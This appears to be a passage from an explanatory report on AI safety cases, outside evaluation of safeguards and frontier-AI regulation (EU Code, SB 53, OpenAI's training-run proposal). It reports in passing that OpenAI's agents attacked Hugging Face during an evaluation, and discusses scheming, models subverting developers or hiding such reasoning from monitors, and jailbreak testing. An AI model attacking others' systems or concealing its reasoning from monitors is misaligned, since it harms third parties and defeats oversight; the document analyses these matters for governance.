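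The example safety case relies on expert judgment for seven of its parts, including the choice of requests, the adjustment for illegal tactics and every input to the uplift model. If the experts have all overlooked an easier route to the harm, that one oversight could make all seven parts wrong.

Developers can protect themselves by choosing cautious values, but the overestimates multiply. If five inputs that are multiplied together are each twice as high as they should be, the estimate is 32 times too high, and the developer will hold back a model whose safeguards work. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative would "cry wolf". They call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but still think it is better than no model.

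### Objections that nobody has answered

Safety engineers call an unanswered objection to a safety case a defeater. A good safety case lists its defeaters, but somebody still has to decide what to do about them.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models weren't capable of harmful scheming. DeepMind identified important defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, but said the argument would still hold in the near future. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the safety case for a safety-critical system may leave a doubt open only if somebody has assessed, communicated and accepted the remaining risk, and nobody can accept that risk while the case has unmitigated defeaters. The reviewers also wanted to know how confident DeepMind was in its main claim, or at least which parts of the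 argument it thought weakest, but DeepMind had not provided this analysis.

A list of objections to a safety argument can impress readers without making the argument any stronger. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, or objections, which are presumably easy to answer, and of numerical confidence scores that developers can manipulate. It recommends recording the reason for each objection, the assumptions behind it and how serious it would be if correct, especially when the developer dismisses it. A reviewer can then check whether the dismissal was justified.

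Some objections are hard to answer because the system keeps changing. An aircraft maker can freeze a design after certifying it. But Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that a company that builds a product on another firm's model may not control when that model changes, so a month-old safety case may describe a system that no longer exists.

In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warned in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a company under tight deadlines can now use AI tools to produce a fluent safety case without understanding the system. Writing a good safety case used to demonstrate that understanding. They proposed that whoever approves a system should have to explain the argument, predict what would happen if parts of it changed, challenge it, and record what they don't understand.

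Barrett and colleagues tried their method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. Part of the safety case relied on taking the agent out of service if it misbehaved. This claim faced three objections about timing, one of which was that switching off the agent does nothing about its code in robots already shipped to customers. They found that working through such objections changed the design as well as the document. They haven't yet tested their questions on real decision-makers, so it isn't known whether the method can distinguish an executive who understands the safety case from one who has rehearsed the answers.

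### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Most of this work concerns the release of a finished model, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI afterwards kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment".

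On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making such evidence a general requirement. Developers of the most advanced models would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or public use of a model.

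Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent, looking for flaws and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody answers a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered weakness that might invalidate the safety case triggers a plan to pause every run it affects.

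The compulsory dissent is probably the best part of the proposal, because it makes someone responsible for finding defeaters. The alerts also suit the threat better than a one-month deadline would, because the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days. OpenAI's monitoring rules, announced in August, give staff 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity.

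The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the proposal a good aspirational list that would put the industry far ahead of where it was. He doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would extend the veto to the board and technical staff, and would count a model's attempt at something forbidden as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. His post also quotes a more basic objection from Sean Heelan, who argued that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead, with as few incidents as possible. Heelan thinks a company should train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems. The two positions set different thresholds for training, and testing can't show which threshold is right.

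By 18 November, OpenAI had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to the public. It has also arranged for outside assessors to examine some of the claims. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will assess four: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's result on the fourth claim will determine how much the evidence for the second and third is worth, because a model that could plan subversion without revealing it in its written reasoning might pass the tests and leave a clean record of internal use.

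## What regulators ask for and whose tests they trust

OpenAI can change its rules on training runs whenever it likes, but laws are harder to drop. The European Union and several US states now have laws about the most capable AI models. A law can require a developer to disclose what it did, run particular tests or let outsiders check its work. The table separates these duties in the main European and Californian texts.

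| Text | Disclosure | Testing | Outside evaluators | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Keep documentation for the regulator and report serious incidents | Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests | Recommended | Binding since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Send the regulator a detailed report before release | Test how well safeguards withstand attacks | Required, with two exceptions | Voluntary |
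| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model | Whatever the developer's framework promises | Describe how the developer uses them | Binding since 1 January 2026 |

### The European code

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) fills in details of testing that the AI Act leaves open. It covers models that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that signing is optional and that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

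If the company with the chemistry filter signed the Code, it would have to do the following:

1. Test whether the filter works as planned, whether anyone has got past it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. The more the decision to release depends on the filter, the more thorough the tests must be.
2. Include attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and get as much out of the model as the people it is worried about could.
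3. Compare the risk with the safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability.
4. Give the EU's AI Office all the relevant results, explain the scoring, and attach at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation.
5. Describe the filter's limitations, and the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold.

This is a good list. The third item is a comparator, which many published tests lack, and the fifth requires the company to write down some of the reasons its own argument might be wrong. But five samples are very few. If a grader got 2% of answers wrong, five random samples would include a mistake only about 10% of the time. The AI Office can and probably should ask for more.

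The Code sets no pass mark for a safeguard. Each developer defines its own levels of risk, adds a safety margin for the chance that attackers get past its safeguards, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer may not go ahead. So the developer must prove that the risk is acceptable but is also the first to judge that proof, and the AI Office sees the reasoning afterwards. Following the Code doesn't conclusively prove that a developer complies with the Act.

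Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators before release. They can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The evaluators should get enough computing power, a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, and enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

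Outside testing continues after release. The developer must give some independent evaluators free access to the model and may not retaliate against them for publishing what they find, as long as they follow rules such as those on user data. The developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. Testing after release could matter more than testing before it, because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

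### Trust but verify

California's SB 53 requires much less testing. It applies to catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess these risks, apply safeguards, and use third parties to check whether the safeguards work. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much third-party evaluators were involved.

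SB 53 sets no minimum for any of this. A company whose framework promised only to run its filter against a public list of old jailbreaks might comply by doing just that. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but nobody can show that a statement is false unless it is specific. "We apply appropriate safeguards" is nearly impossible to refute, while "outside experts spent 500 hours on this version and found no universal jailbreak" is easy to check.

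The thinking behind the law comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains how the approach is supposed to work. Developers hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. Public bodies then check the developers' claims. The resulting evidence should help lawmakers write better rules later.

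Singer and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the level of detail in developers' frameworks as an open question. This may be the most important question for anyone judging safeguards, because the state can't verify anything in a vague framework.

California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in Illinois (SB 315) and New York, according to Singer and colleagues. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

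As introduced in 2025, another Californian bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. A developer that could choose its own certifier would have had a reason to choose a lenient one. According to CIO Dive, California aims to build a more modest auditing framework that would help businesses find outside assessors but leave audits voluntary. An expert from the Center for Democracy and Technology's AI Governance Lab told the publication that she saw the framework as a first step towards requiring more audits.

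### What counts as a proper test

The laws leave most of the technical detail to standards, and the standards are voluntary too. The one most relevant to outside evaluators is AEF-1, from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio's *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* describes how one of its authors applies it. SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology. To follow AEF-1, it does these things:

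- It asks for a model as close as possible to the one users will get, and for another without safeguards. It reports which versions it received and whether its access was sufficient.
- It discloses its funding and other conflicts of interest, and never accepts money that depends on the results.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis.
- It reports its results with enough detail about tools and settings for readers to interpret them.
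- It lets the developer remove confidential business information from a report, but not unfavourable results.

SecureBio also takes its own precautions against developers tuning models to its tests. It keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on those. It gives developers only summary scores, so they can't see which tasks a model failed.

As SecureBio describes it, AEF-1 contains little about statistics, so an evaluator could apparently follow every rule on access and conflicts of interest while using 20 prompts and a bad grader. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* fills part of that gap. It proposes that evaluators share at least the test's purpose, the method, the model's settings, any conflicts of interest, and the statistical information readers need to judge how uncertain the result is.

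Government standards are still at an early stage. *Outline: Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation*, from the US agency NIST, proposes a general framework to help organisations design their own tests. NIST deliberately avoided prescribing methods because they are changing so quickly. The standard therefore won't specify how many prompts to use. NIST's separate statistical guidance is more helpful on that, but it is voluntary. NIST intends to hand its draft standard to the international standards bodies, where the agency will have no more influence than a typical contributor.

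NAAIMES comes from a network that includes the EU and government institutes from Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. It does not cover safeguards, though its authority would make it the natural place for a shared standard on testing them. Guidance for developers from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends third-party assessments to confirm a company's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise, but only "where appropriate", which the companies decide themselves.

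### Four days with Astra

AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit and then got only four business days, or six calendar days, according to a disclosure quoted by NPR. SecureBio also had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 for only six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April 2026.

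The missing time limits which discovery rates a test can rule out. Suppose five red-teamers work eight hours a day on the chemistry filter and find no universal jailbreak. After four days they have worked 160 hours, which rules out discovery rates above about one per 53 hours. If they still found none after 20 days, they could rule out rates above about one per 267 hours. A longer test also gives each person more time to learn. People who found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's later tests reported spending 27 hours on average, and each tester would have only 32 hours in four days.

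Keeping a test short weakens the evidence from a failure much less than the evidence from a pass. A universal jailbreak found on the second day is just as real as one found on the nineteenth. Regulators should therefore accept a failure found in a rushed evaluation but give much less weight to a pass.

AEF-1 made SecureBio disclose how little time it had, so readers could give its results less weight, but it didn't get SecureBio any more time. The disclosure is useful, but AEF-1 falls far short of the standards for medicines or aircraft, where an inadequate test can stop a product from going on sale.

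Timing can also determine which safeguards outsiders get to test. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI turned off its biological filters so that evaluators could measure the model's capabilities. SecureBio tested the safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organisations on 26 June 2026. The model answered 99% of safe biology prompts correctly but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse over 90%.

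FAR.AI tested the same model in July and got a much more favorable result, finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,500 prepared attempts. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI was looking for a single trick that unlocks most forbidden requests in a subject, while SecureBio counted refusals of individual prompts, some of which OpenAI may never have meant to block. The two groups may also have tested different configurations. An official who read only one of the reports would have a badly incomplete idea of the safeguards.

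### Evaluators who need the companies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators accept short deadlines because the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

Evaluators can depend on companies for access even when they take no fees. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has disclosed that it has access to unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses. It says these benefits give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Otherwise it takes no payment from them or their employees, and it controls its own research methods. METR still published a critical report on OpenAI's agents, so the incentive evidently doesn't prevent it from publishing bad news.

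Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a more ordinary conflict of interest. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Embedded evaluators can see a model's development over months, which could solve the problem of the four-day test. But Accenture also has a business promoting Anthropic's products to large companies. NPR found no mention of the potential conflict in either company's press release, and Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment. An accounting firm with a similar relationship to an audit client would at least have to explain how it kept the two jobs separate.

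Even a mild conflict of interest can make a pass much weaker evidence that a safeguard works. Suppose a good safeguard passes an honest test 90% of the time and a bad one passes 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the safeguard is good by 9. Now suppose the evaluator, hoping to be invited back, turns one failure in ten into a pass. Good safeguards now pass 91% of the time and bad ones 19%, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 4.8. As with short tests, a failure still counts as strongly against the safeguard as before.

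The other problem is that many assessors are small organisations that could easily come to depend financially on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Public funding is one solution. The European Commission has hired a group led by FAR.AI to monitor how AI might increase access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Over three years, SecureBio, a member of the group, will supply the Commission with biological evaluations and check their quality. This gives the regulator tests that no developer paid for, but it doesn't greatly widen the range of testers, since SecureBio also tests models for OpenAI and sometimes asks companies to cover its costs.

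Experts also move between policy research, AI companies and government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the California report and contributed to the Carnegie one, has since joined Anthropic. One of the Carnegie report's advisers has joined OpenAI, and another of its writers now works for the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. The Carnegie report discloses all three moves. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, but a regulator who wants an expert with no ties to the industry will have few to choose from.

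*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling outside assessments by how much confidence they justify. Its four levels run from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. The four-day test of Astra would belong near the bottom of any such scale. A label would help officials who have no time to read the methods section, provided the company being assessed doesn't choose it.

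Requiring audits doesn't guarantee useful ones. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that made employers obtain audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The article warns that a badly designed audit system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company might cite a narrow audit in court as proof that it had been careful.

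### Has a safeguard test ever changed an official decision?

A regulator has acted on at least one finding about a safeguard. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department temporarily restricted Claude Fable 5 in response to a jailbreak that outside researchers had reported.

This is a strange precedent, because the finding didn't come from a planned evaluation with a threshold set in advance. But it shows that officials can act very quickly on a reported failure.

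Cases where a good result persuaded an official to allow something are harder to document. Neither SB 53 nor the European code requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, so there may be no official decision for a result to change. The reports developers send to the AI Office are also largely confidential, so outsiders might never find out if one changed an official's mind.

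### How much evidence should a rule need?

The Commerce Department acted before anyone had settled how dangerous the jailbreak was. People have long argued about whether AI policy should let governments act under that kind of uncertainty.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding too much evidence before regulating leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil-fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The researchers think the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and they list 15 ways to do so.

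Hiscott (2025) adds in *Smokescreen* that the evidence comes largely from people with a stake in the answer. AI companies do much of the safety research and have become more secretive about it. She cites a 2020 study which found that 88% of AI faculty at a few prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them. If regulators must wait for proof before they act, companies that control the evidence have a reason not to look for that proof.

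The case for waiting is also stronger than its critics tend to admit. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that acting too early can entrench policies that don't work. That risk is especially clear with evaluation methods. If a 2023 law had required developers to report scores from the early graders that only checked for stock refusal phrases, companies might still be optimising for a measure that researchers have since abandoned. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest kind of AI effectively. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, replied in effect that evaluations are still among the best evidence the industry has.

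Hiscott's partial answer is to distinguish rules about process from rules about substance. In the food industry, a nutrition label is a process rule and a ban on an ingredient is a substantive one. Requiring developers to register models, document risks and report on their safeguards is like requiring a label. It burdens them less than a ban would, and regulators can use the information to judge whether a stricter rule is justified.

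The formula for accepting a safeguard also works for accepting a rule. If a needless ban would do as much damage as a needed one would prevent, officials should want at least a 50% chance that the danger is real. If a needless reporting rule would do only a ninth of the damage that a needed one would prevent, a 10% chance is enough. It is therefore reasonable to support SB 53 on evidence that wouldn't justify banning a model. But if nobody enforces a reporting rule, or reads the reports and acts on them, the rule is just as burdensome and prevents almost none of the damage.

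The burden of proof is a harder problem for safeguards than for reporting rules, because the evidence is usually ambiguous. A developer that must prove an extremely rare harm won't happen may need millions of clean trials, and even a good safeguard will fail to meet that standard. But if the regulator must prove that a safeguard doesn't work, a developer can keep its product on sale by giving evaluators only four days to test it. A workable rule would put the burden on the developer but specify in advance what it has to show, such as that testers approved by the regulator found no universal jailbreak in a set number of hours. The European code comes closest, since it already covers evaluators' time and qualifications, but it still lets each developer decide what result is good enough.
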